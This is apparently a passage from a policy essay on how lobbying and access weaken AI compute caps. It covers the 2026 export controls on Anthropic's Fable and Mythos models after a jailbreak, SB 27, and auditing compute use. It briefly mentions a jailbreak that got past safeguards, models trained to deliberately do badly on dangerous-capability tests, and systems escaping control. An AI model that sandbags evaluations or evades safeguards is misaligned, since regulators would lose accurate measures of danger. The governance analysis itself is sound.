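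Anthropic's Mythos models are exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company had offered them only to selected organisations. On 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards against misuse. Researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting the model that got past some of those safeguards. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

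Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. Jassy added that the hacking skills of every developer's frontier models were a concern. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

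At 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Shortly after 5 p.m., Lutnick sent a letter requiring government approval before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use them. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the letter also covered its own foreign employees. By 10 p.m., Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

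The two sides disagree about what led to the controls. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials described the controls as a last resort (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A person familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at the company.

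People close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection. They also said officials never explained the threat in detail. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and simple, and that people could do the same with other models.

Several outsiders at least partly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked only the sort of questions a system's defenders would ask. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought the order stood on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed the export laws for models that the public uses over the internet. Dean Ball, a former Trump official, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

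Amazon's warning came before the order, and Jassy had access. But Herrera and Nolan note that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic when it added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 that could use Mythos. Some suspected that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, although their evidence is unclear. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Some restriction on Mythos might have come anyway, and the warnings from Amazon and the other companies probably determined when it came.

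Amazon, one of Anthropic's owners, had therefore used private access to officials to tighten a limit, the reverse of what the fund did in Orrin's case. Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic's sales suffered, which makes its warning more credible. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

### Why the government lifted the controls

Amodei spent the weekend calling officials, and by Sunday senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. The talks stalled on Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but many security experts say no developer knows how to build them. By Thursday the two sides were working on a different arrangement, in which they would decide together how to judge whether future jailbreaks were dangerous.

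In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. He cited "significant progress" in daily talks and safeguards for these trusted partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). In return, Anthropic committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for its models. Foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed organisations could use Mythos again. Lutnick did not mention Fable in the letter, but by 1 July the government had lifted the controls on both models, according to Semafor's *US ends ban on exports of Anthropic’s advanced AI* (2026).

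The approaches to officials came first, and Anthropic certainly had access. It argued its own case under its own name, so this was mostly direct influence. The rival explanations are strong. The order was legally weak, cut off allied governments and businesses, and kept a popular American product off the market.

It is harder to judge whether Anthropic solved the problem. If it had fixed the jailbreak, Amazon's researchers could have shown that by repeating their test. A commitment to cooperate on future releases does not make Fable safer. The government had reportedly demanded unbreakable safeguards. It could not have got those, so it must have settled for less, and a continuing say over releases was worth having.

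OpenAI's experience suggests that Anthropic's poor relations with the White House were not the whole explanation. OpenAI was on better terms with the president, and at the G7 summit during the dispute Sam Altman sat beside Trump while Amodei sat across the table. Yet *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the administration pressed OpenAI that same month to limit its newest model to about 20 approved partners. The similar treatment suggests that officials were genuinely worried about powerful new models.

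Industry representatives feared that lobbying too hard might bring export controls on them as well. A policy adviser to several leading developers described them as "walking on eggshells". Saif Khan, a former Commerce official under Biden, blamed a lack of preparation and called the process "almost vibes-based". A regulator that can ban a product in an afternoon and restore it by letter has great power over companies, but outsiders cannot easily check why it used that power.

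The removal of the controls looks like ordinary bargaining, in which Anthropic got its products back and the government got influence over later ones. It might also have been a legitimate correction of an order that went too far, as critics argued. There is little sign that Anthropic captured anyone in government.

### The order Trump postponed

In the month before the controls on Fable, Trump nearly signed an executive order on the same kind of model. Under the draft, developers would voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review before release. The draft expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. The review could last up to 90 days, according to Particle.news' *Trump Postpones AI Executive Order After Tech Leaders Raise Concerns* (2026).

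The White House called off the signing on 21 May, a few hours before it was due. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks, who had left his job as AI and crypto czar in late March, called Trump that day to object. It also mentions similar calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. All three had interests in the matter, since Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that develop advanced models and Sacks is a venture capitalist.

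Semafor reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the campaign succeeded because Musk and others could appeal to officials who wanted faster AI development, including some at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. OpenAI, by contrast, supported the order.

Musk denied influencing the decision and wrote that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. If that is right, their conversation fails the first question in the test because it came after the decision. His account would not rule out earlier approaches to staff, and it has no bearing on the reported call from Sacks.

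Trump told reporters of the AI executive order, "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback*, 2026). He also worried that the order might hold back a growing industry in its race with China. A source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation", but added that Sacks hated the order too (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

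Trump's dislike of regulation explains the decision well but not its timing, since he presumably disliked regulation just as much when his staff arranged the ceremony. The objections from Sacks and the industry are the best-documented explanation for the change in the final hours. Trump may also have looked closely at the text only that day, and nobody has published a record of the conversations that would rule this out.

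Trump signed an order 12 days later, on 2 June. It was still voluntary and asked for a 30-day review. If the 90-day figure is right, the longest review was now two-thirds shorter. Other parts of government and industry were also arguing over the text, and any of them could have secured the shorter period.

Influence therefore probably delayed the order and may have made it milder. But both versions were voluntary for developers, so there was no binding limit to weaken. Ten days after the signing, the government used compulsory export controls on Anthropic instead.

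### Comparing the cases

| | Nvidia's H20 and H200 | Removal of controls on Fable and Mythos | Postponed executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Lobbying and meetings came before both main concessions | Anthropic's approaches came before both releases | Sacks reportedly called first; Musk denies doing so |
| Access | Huang met Trump; Nvidia helped to draft H200 terms | Amodei and senior staff dealt with top officials | Reported calls to Trump and approaches to staff |
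| Stated reason | Trade, competition, Chinese dependence on US technology | Progress in talks, safeguards, cooperation | Dislike of parts of the text; race with China |
| Main rival explanation | Bargaining with China | Doubtful legality, pressure from allies, a possible fix | Trump's own dislike of regulation |
| Likely outcome without influence | Perhaps some sales, on different terms | Controls probably lifted or narrowed later | Probably signed on 21 May |
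| Best reading | Influence helped to weaken a binding limit | Ordinary bargaining | Influence delayed a voluntary measure |

The entries for what would have happened otherwise are the least certain. Only the Nvidia case provides good evidence that influence weakened a binding limit, and that evidence is stronger for the terms of the H200 sales than for the decision to allow them. The Nvidia case is also the one in which the government cared least about whether the looser rule was safe.

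Access to officials was the easiest thing to show, but it was the least useful evidence of whether influence changed the limits. Huang, Amodei and Sacks could all reach the top of the government, yet the results ranged from a lucrative licence to a partial release after two weeks of talks. The drafts of the H200 terms, the results of any new test of Fable, and a log of calls on 21 May would be much more useful.

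None of these measures capped a developer's total compute. The H20 and H200 restrictions limited the sale of particular chips to Chinese companies, which could still buy Huawei chips or rent Nvidia chips abroad. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China.

The rule of November 2026 comes closest to a cap, because it sets a threshold for computing power. A data centre needs a licence once it provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The threshold applies to the combined use of all Chinese customers at one data centre or several linked ones, so a developer could rent smaller amounts from several unconnected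 data centres without triggering it. The rule also measures the chips' speed, not how much work they do over a year.

The controls on Fable and Mythos restricted who could use the models, but not Anthropic's use of its chips. The company's American staff could have kept training a successor while the controls were in force. The executive order called for a review before release, but by then a developer has already used the compute for training.

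A real cap on every frontier developer would also face different politics, because it might give them all a shared reason to ask for more compute. In all three disputes, companies were on both sides: Amodei opposed selling chips to China, Amazon reported a flaw in the product of a company it partly owned, and OpenAI supported the order that others tried to stop. Officials could therefore hear the case for a restriction from someone in the industry.

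## Writing limits that are hard to weaken

A compute cap has seven main weak points, from the definition of what counts to the renewal of the law. No wording protects all of them, but good drafting makes weakening a cap slower and more visible, and makes it harder to favour a single company.

California is now considering a bill with several of these weak points. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. From April 2027 it would limit the share of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier research, and make them wait before using a new model in that research. The bill does not yet specify the share or the length of the wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) but list several ways for developers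 to get round it.

| Weak point | How the cap loosens | Drafting choices that help |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | A developer relabels its research or chooses a favourable way to count | One counting method for everyone; doubtful work counts |
| Thresholds | Algorithms improve, or a regulator raises the number | Automatic tightening; preset conditions for relaxing |
| Exemptions | Work moves into the exempt category | Few exemptions, each with a limit on quantity |
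| Waivers | An official makes an exception for one company | A safety test, published reasons, a second body's consent |
| Budgets | The legislature pays for too few inspectors | A levy fixed by formula |
| Enforcement choices | The only enforcer declines to act | A second enforcer; penalties tied to revenue |
| Renewal | The law expires, or another bill quietly repeals it | No expiry date; a separate vote on repeal |

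### What counts towards the cap

Pistillo and colleagues point out that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run and leave out fine-tuning and other later work, which can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. The EU's AI Act counts all the computing meant to make a model more capable before release, including the generation of artificial training data. A cap needs this broader definition, because under the narrow one a developer could avoid the cap by moving work out of pretraining.

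SB 27 would let each developer choose how to measure its operations. Lifland and colleagues expect developers to choose the method, and assign jobs to chips, in whatever way gives the lowest figure for research. A company with many types of chip could do this more easily than one with a single type. The regulator could avoid the problem by publishing a single conversion table for all chips and applying it to every developer.

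Defining capabilities research is harder. Larsen and Dean concede that they cannot define it crisply. They count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also improves safety. Under that rule, a doubtful project counts against the allowance unless the developer can show that it should not. Larsen and Dean also warn that developers can misclassify work without deliberate deception. A team under pressure to meet a target can honestly decide one borderline case after another in its own favour.

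A cap can also miss work that somebody else does. Under SB 27, a start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research with no waiting period, and the compute would not count towards the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would get back to the developer. The law could count research that others do under contract to a developer, or in return for its money or chips, but informal exchanges would be difficult to catch.

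### Numbers or judgments of risk

A government could try to limit danger directly. The AI Futures Project describes an option in which outside assessors would estimate each developer's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would forbid any company from exceeding a limit such as 1% a month. The group thinks this would be the best system if the assessors estimated the risk well. Developers would have a reason to choose safer but less efficient methods, which a compute cap does not reward, and they could move faster when they had strong evidence of safety.

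Even so, the group would start with simpler rules, and it gives a political argument for compute limits. A compute limit applies to every frontier company, so a government cannot use it to punish one it dislikes. A company could still bribe officials to ignore forbidden work, but an investigator could prove the violation by comparing the company's logs with the limit. By contrast, if an assessor puts a company's risk at 0.8% when a colleague would have said 1.2%, nobody can prove that the lower figure was biased. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and the group thinks it is hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure.

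The dispute over Fable and Mythos supports the argument, since officials restricted and then restored Anthropic's models by letter, without referring to any limit set in advance. A harm-based rule has the same weakness even when it contains numbers, because someone has to predict how much harm a model could do. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the company's draft would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. The draft would also make the Commerce Department effectively the only agency able to stop a model, so developers would know which agency they had to persuade.

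But compute rules can still treat developers unequally. A legislator can choose a threshold with particular companies in mind. SB 27's research cap covers developers that have spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill targets five companies. An official can also choose which of the five to investigate first. Every research cap also depends on someone's judgment of which projects count as capabilities research.

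Numerical rules are still harder to weaken, because the judgments they require are smaller and easier to check. A second reviewer can compare a disputed project with similar ones, but nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe that way. A law can also let officials use their judgment to bring companies under the rules but not to exempt them. Similarly, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission extend the duties for models above the Act's threshold to a model below it that is equally capable.

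### How fast a fixed cap loosens

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that, as algorithms improve, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The researchers placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, measured how much capability extra compute adds within families of models that share a training recipe, and attributed the remaining improvement over time to better algorithms.

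If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of *g* each year, a result that needs *C* operations today will need *C* / *g*ᵗ after *t* years. If *g* is 6, a result that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁶ / 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in two years. A developer under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP could legally produce it after about 15 months.

The answer depends heavily on the rate. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found much slower progress in image recognition between 2012 and 2019, when the compute needed to match an early system halved every 16 months. These are the results for different estimates:

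| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after two years for a 10²⁶ FLOP result |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, lowest | None | 10²⁶ |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Scher and colleagues' historical trend | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues, highest | 50-fold | 4 × 10²² |

Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three model families, all made by Meta, which gave yearly rates of 5, 4 and 20. Over two years, estimates based on rates of 4 and 20 would differ by a factor of 25. A developer arguing for a looser cap could truthfully cite the lowest rate. Google DeepMind paid for the study, and two of the study's five authors work there. The code is public, so others can check the result, but a law that relied on such estimates would give developers a new reason to fund the research behind them.

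Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones, so a low cap might loosen more slowly than the table suggests. But AI now does much of the work of improving algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from an outside investigation that Anthropic's progress has probably already reached twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. Rates from earlier years may therefore be too low to estimate how quickly a cap would loosen now.

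In December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that older compute thresholds are already out of date. According to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The 2023 executive order and California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, so they would not have covered most of these models.

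Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion. Anthropic used to call 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point for regulation, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵, according to the Chinese report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals. If so, the lower threshold would newly cover more of its own models than of theirs, which makes the recommendation more credible. The largest laboratories usually keep the amount of compute they use for training secret.

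On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. If a frontier model needs so little compute, a group of chips too small for inspectors to notice may soon be enough to train one. A reply pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, so the strongest may have used more. The treaty drafts that ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP have more room than a law set at 10²⁶, but if the compute needed falls sixfold a year, they would lose that advantage in less than three years.

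Exemptions can also go stale. Lifland and colleagues' main objection to SB 27 is that its cap and waiting period both exempt models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. They think a new model below that line could probably beat the older, larger models that would be allowed after a wait of several months. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a new model just under the line would match a nine-month-old model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Bigger old models would stay ahead for longer, unless algorithms are improving faster than that. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

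Regulators could limit the results of training instead of the compute used. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a newly pretrained model predicts text. Better algorithms lower the loss, so they would not make such a limit outdated as they do a compute cap. But pretraining loss does not reflect gains from the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code, so a developer could add a great deal of capability there without approaching the limit. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks that a full system of limits would have to make up for.

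### Letting the number fall automatically

Someone therefore has to keep lowering the cap, and every revision gives developers another chance to argue against it. The 2023 executive order gave this job to the commerce secretary, the AI Act gives it to the European Commission, and Senate Bill 1047 would have created a new state office for it. Under SB 27, California's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill in *RTFB*, but would not have a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively.

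If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, a regulator would have to cut a cap on training runs by about 36% each quarter to hold capability steady. A developer can therefore benefit from delay even if it eventually loses the argument. If it persuades the regulator to wait six months for better data, the cap will in effect have loosened by a factor of about 2.4.

A law can make the cap fall on a fixed schedule unless the regulator publishes evidence for a change. Developers would then have to ask openly for relief, instead of benefiting whenever officials did nothing. Pistillo and colleagues discuss a related idea, "effective compute", which adjusts a threshold for better algorithms, much as an index adjusts wages for inflation. They note that there is no agreed way to calculate it. A fixed schedule is cruder, but it gives developers no calculation to dispute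 each quarter.

The schedule could also be wrong. If the cap fell sixfold a year while algorithms improved only threefold, it would be four times too strict after two years. Even if sixfold were the right rate, a cap that started at 10²⁵ operations would fall to 10²² in less than four years, and sixteen H100 chips can do that many in a week. Universities and small firms would then be under the same cap as the largest developers. Senate Bill 1047 avoided this by covering only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, but a cost threshold exempts dangerous models that are cheap to train.

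The best compromise is probably to let the number fall automatically and set conditions in advance for slowing or reversing the fall. Under Pachocki's proposal, for example, developers would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. The law should describe the milestone before anyone knows which company will reach it first. It should also require outside testing, because Pistillo and colleagues warn that developers could train a model to deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

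A regulator that needs to tighten limits faster than the schedule should not have to wait for a long consultation. Congress can authorise an agency to issue a rule first and take public comments afterwards. A law could allow this for tightening limits but require the agency to take comments before loosening them.

### Europe's surplus of emissions permits

The European Union's carbon market shows how a cap can be too loose from the start. The market opened with a trial phase from 2005 to 2007, in which power stations and factories needed a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. National governments decided how many permits to issue, subject to the European Commission's approval, and gave nearly all of them away. They had little verified data on past emissions, so they relied heavily on companies' own figures and on growth forecasts. Each government also had a reason to be generous,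 because a strict limit would put its own industry at a disadvantage.

In spring 2006, the first verified figures showed that companies had emitted about 4% less in 2005 than their permits allowed. The price of a permit, which had reached about €30, roughly halved within weeks. Because companies could not carry permits over into the next phase, the permits were almost worthless by the end of 2007. No company had needed a waiver, because the cap was higher than the total amount companies wanted to emit.

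Influence only partly explains the surplus. Governments also had too little data, and some companies added to the surplus by cutting their emissions. Still, a company that wanted a loose cap only had to give its government a high forecast. Setting the caps as precise numbers did not prevent this, because the numbers were based on figures from the companies being capped.

The EU's later reforms are useful models for a compute cap. The Commission used the verified figures to cut the caps that governments had proposed for the second phase. From 2013, a single European cap replaced the national ones and fell by a fixed amount every year. In 2019, a reserve began withdrawing surplus permits by formula.

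A government preparing a compute cap should likewise measure how developers use their chips before it sets the percentage. It should measure a period that ended before it announced the cap, so that nobody can inflate the starting figure. The missing percentage in SB 27 creates a similar risk, because a cap set slightly above what developers already use would have no real effect.

### Statute or agency rule

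A legislature can set a compute cap in a statute or let an agency set it. An agency can act faster and hire specialists, but a president or minister can pressure it in private. Changing a statute requires a public vote, but the lobbying starts before the law passes. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's 2025 frontier AI law lost safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied against them.

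A statute can also be easier to undo than it seems. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 included a "push-out" rule for swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or the price of oil. The statute itself clearly required banks with federal deposit insurance to move their riskier swaps into separate companies that the government would not support.

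The banks could get Congress to weaken the push-out rule without having to persuade a regulator. In 2013 the New York Times reported that Citigroup's recommendations accounted for more than 70 of the 85 lines in a House bill to remove most of the rule. The House passed the bill, but the Senate never voted on it. In December 2014, negotiators put very similar language into a $1.1 trillion spending bill that Congress had to pass to keep the government open. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, called legislators to ask for their support. Senator Elizabeth Warren led opposition to the provision, but Congress passed the spending bill, and the rule now covers only a small group of swaps.

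Ben Bernanke, as chairman of the Federal Reserve, had also opposed the rule in 2010, arguing that it would make the financial system less safe. The House bill had support from both parties, so Congress might eventually have changed the rule anyway. But the spending bill let the change pass without a separate Senate vote, in which legislators would have had to defend it on its merits.

The long transition also helped the banks. Regulators had given the largest banks until July 2015 to comply, so Congress gutted the rule before it had fully taken effect, when nobody could point to a benefit that the public would lose. A compute cap with a long transition would face the same danger, which is one reason to start with a simple limit that developers can meet within weeks.

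Congress cannot stop a later Congress from repealing a cap. The House and Senate have rules against using spending bills to change other laws, but they often waive those rules. A cap with no expiry date is still harder to remove, because its opponents need a majority to repeal it. If it lapsed after two years, they could end it by blocking a vote on renewal. The statute should set the limit, its schedule and the test for waivers, and leave technical details such as chip conversion to the agency.

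Congress can also override a state law. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). No member of Congress has formally introduced it. If it passed in that form, developers could avoid much of SB 27, no matter how well California had drafted it.

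### Waivers, budgets and penalties

Orrin got its waiver because the regulator could exempt runs "of national economic importance", and almost any large run would qualify. A better test would require the applicant to show that the run was no more dangerous than one the cap already allowed. The regulator would publish its reasons and the evidence before the waiver took effect, and any other company with equally good evidence could claim the same treatment. Under these rules, the regulator would have had to publish Orrin's file, which contained the minister's letter and no evidence about safety.

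Requiring officials to publish their reasons for a waiver achieves little if the law accepts any reason. Officials openly explained why they allowed Nvidia's H20 sales, but their reasons had nothing to do with the purpose of the restriction. The statute should list the acceptable grounds and let a court cancel a waiver granted on any other ground. It should also cap the total compute that waivers can allow each year, so that many small exceptions cannot undo the rule.

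If weakening a limit requires a second body's consent, a developer has to persuade two sets of officials. This helps only if the two answer to different people. An economy ministry and a regulator whose head the economy minister appoints would be a poor pair. In the United States, the second body could not be a committee of Congress, because the Supreme Court struck down vetoes of that kind in 1983. It could be an independent safety board, though a president could try to fill the board with allies.

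Loosening a cap should require approval from two bodies, but one body should be able to tighten it alone. If tightening also required both, a developer could block it by winning over either one. To guard against a hasty or vindictive order, an emergency restriction could expire after a few weeks unless the second body confirmed it.

The regulator's budget needs similar protection. The spending bill that gutted the push-out rule also gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates swaps, only $250 million of the $280 million the president had requested. A compute regulator could be funded by a levy on developers, set by a formula in the statute. The levy should not depend on the amount of capabilities research, because the regulator would then get more money by allowing more research. Charging each developer a small percentage of its revenue would avoid this, although the legislature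 could still change the formula.

Only the attorney general could enforce SB 27, so enforcement would depend on one elected official's priorities. Giving a second enforcer, such as another state agency, the power to sue would reduce that risk. The maximum fine for each violation on each day would be the greater of $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue, which the bill also leaves blank. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so $1 million would be a minor expense. A fine of 0.1% of its annual revenue would be about $33 million a day, which would be much harder to ignore.

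### When no regulator is independent

Most of these safeguards rely on officials who can refuse a request from their own government. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, assumes that every country has such officials. It proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models and a licensing system based largely on compute. National regulators, independent of politicians, could stop training runs and revoke licences.

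China has no regulators of that kind. Its agencies follow the Communist Party's priorities and tend to enforce rules in bursts when the leadership demands it. Local governments also make enforcement harder, because Beijing rewards their leaders for growth and investment. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. Enforcement improved when the central government sent its own inspectors. A city might protect a favored AI laboratory from a compute cap as those officials protected local industry.

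China's civil nuclear industry is a more realistic model. Its regulators sit inside Party-led ministries, but the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, also carries out inspections. A compute treaty could similarly rely on competent national inspectors who aren't independent of the Party but whose work foreigners can check. The need for foreign checks is another argument for numerical limits, because foreign inspectors can count chips and examine the records of a training run but would struggle to challenge another government's opinion that a model is safe.

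Foreign inspection would help when cities and companies disobey the national government, but not if the national leadership itself decided to cheat. China's incentive to comply may also weaken as it learns to make better chips and depends less on foreign suppliers. The United States has a similar problem, since the office that licensed the H200 sales answers to the president, who had promised them to Xi Jinping.

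Reciprocal treaty duties partly replace independence by giving each government foreign-policy reasons to refuse its own industry. If the United States could grant a waiver only after notifying China, and China could then demand an inspection or suspend its own duties, an American company seeking the waiver would have to overcome opposition from diplomats and defence officials. A Chinese company would face the same opposition in Beijing.

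If a treaty lets each country raise its limit whenever the other does, one successful lobbying campaign in either country could loosen the cap in both. Developers would also have a reason to exaggerate foreign cheating. The treaty could reduce these risks by starting with inspections, then restricting chip supplies to the country that broke the limit, and allowing matching increases only as a last resort. Restricting supplies would work less well against a country that makes its own chips.

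### An exemption for an international project

Some treaty proposals would ban training above a set limit for everyone except a joint international laboratory. Pistillo and colleagues describe one version, in which a multinational consortium working on AI safety could exceed the limit. Supporters hope that governments will accept a strict cap more readily if they share in the benefits of what the laboratory builds. A single project would also remove the pressure to race and let scientists study powerful systems under heavy security.

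Opponents reply that the exemption contradicts the reason for the cap. If nobody knows how to build such a system safely, an international laboratory's system could escape control just as a company's could. If the threshold is low enough for the laboratory to exceed it safely, governments will want to exceed it for their own important projects. The public can also understand a limit that applies to everybody, whereas an exemption invites every government to ask why it isn't exempt too.

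The exemption would also attract political influence. The laboratory would need chips, data centres and experienced researchers, and the capped developers are the obvious suppliers. Their former staff could run the only project allowed to train larger models, while the companies lobbied for contracts and access to its results. An investor who could not get Orrin a waiver might try to have it appointed as a contractor.

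The opponents have the better case while nobody can show that a larger model would be safe. A treaty could still create the laboratory, hold it to the same cap as everyone else, and give it a large budget for safety research below that cap. If its scientists later found convincing evidence that larger models were safe, member states could consider raising the cap under conditions they had already agreed on.

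## Checking compute use with auditors the developer does not control

Under a compute cap, the developer would supply most of the figures the government needs to set the limit, enforce it and judge whether it works. The developer could therefore influence all three without contacting any official. Europe's first carbon caps were too loose partly because governments relied on companies' own figures.

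A developer gains from overstating its use of compute for restricted work before a cap starts, and from understating it once the cap is in force. Suppose Orrin spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and the government wants to halve that share. If Orrin reports 80%, the government will set the limit at 40% instead of 32%. Orrin may not need to lie to produce a higher or lower figure, because there are several defensible ways to count.

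Outsiders have little data to check the developer's figures against. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material the company cannot share publicly. Still, compute is easier to check than most of what a developer does. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) includes the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon.

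### From job logs to published shares

Under the AI Futures Project's method, Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, a developer regularly reports how it divides its compute, and an outside auditor checks the report. The auditor has to establish that the compute it can see follows the reported split, and that the developer has no other compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for pacing AI needs this check, except those that shut off the chips. For example, nobody can enforce a waiting period for new models without knowing which models are running on which chips.

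In Larsen and Dean's procedure, the developer first logs every job, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also identifies the code and data. For jobs that run a finished model, it records the model, the number of tokens (word fragments) processed and whether the developer later trains on customers' conversations. If an AI agent starts another job, the log links the two, so an auditor can trace a chain of automated experiments back to its origin.

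The developer then converts all its chip-hours into one unit, such as hours on an H100. People and AI classifiers sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work. The developer also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet in use.

Suppose Orrin has 1.4 million chip-hours available in a reporting period: 1 million on H100s and 400,000 on a newer chip. The regulator rates an hour on the newer chip as 2.5 H100-hours, so the total is 1 million + (400,000 × 2.5), or 2 million H100-hours.

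| Use | Hours on H100s | Hours on newer chips | H100-equivalent hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 700,000 | 40,000 | 800,000 | 40% |
| Capabilities research | 100,000 | 320,000 | 900,000 | 45% |
| Safety research | 100,000 | 20,000 | 150,000 | 7.5% |
| Idle | 100,000 | 20,000 | 150,000 | 7.5% |

Without the conversion, capabilities research would appear to take only 30% of the compute (420,000 of 1.4 million hours), because Orrin does most of its research on the better chips. The research share would be 41% at a conversion rate of 2 H100-hours and 48% at a rate of 3. Both rates might be reasonable, since a new chip can be twice as fast at one kind of job and three times as fast at another. If the regulator left idle chips out of the total, the research share would rise from 45% to 49%.

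Larsen and Dean suggest publishing the shares every two weeks, along with the conversion rates, the methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The developer would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had not counted as capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

The sample size determines how likely outsiders are to find mistakes. If a fraction *p* of the supposedly exempt compute is in the wrong category, the chance that a sample of *n* projects includes at least one mistake is about 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 30 projects, the chance is 96% if 10% of the compute is misclassified, but only 45% if 2% is. Sampling 150 projects would raise the chance in the 2% case to about 95%. The outsiders would still have to recognise the mistake from the project's description.

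Larsen and Dean want developers to publish the figures where false statements carry a penalty. They would begin with the safety framework that California's 2025 frontier AI law requires, and later use financial reports or a dedicated regulation. They expect that a chief executive who faced real liability would make the company check its figures more carefully.

### Safety research or capabilities research?

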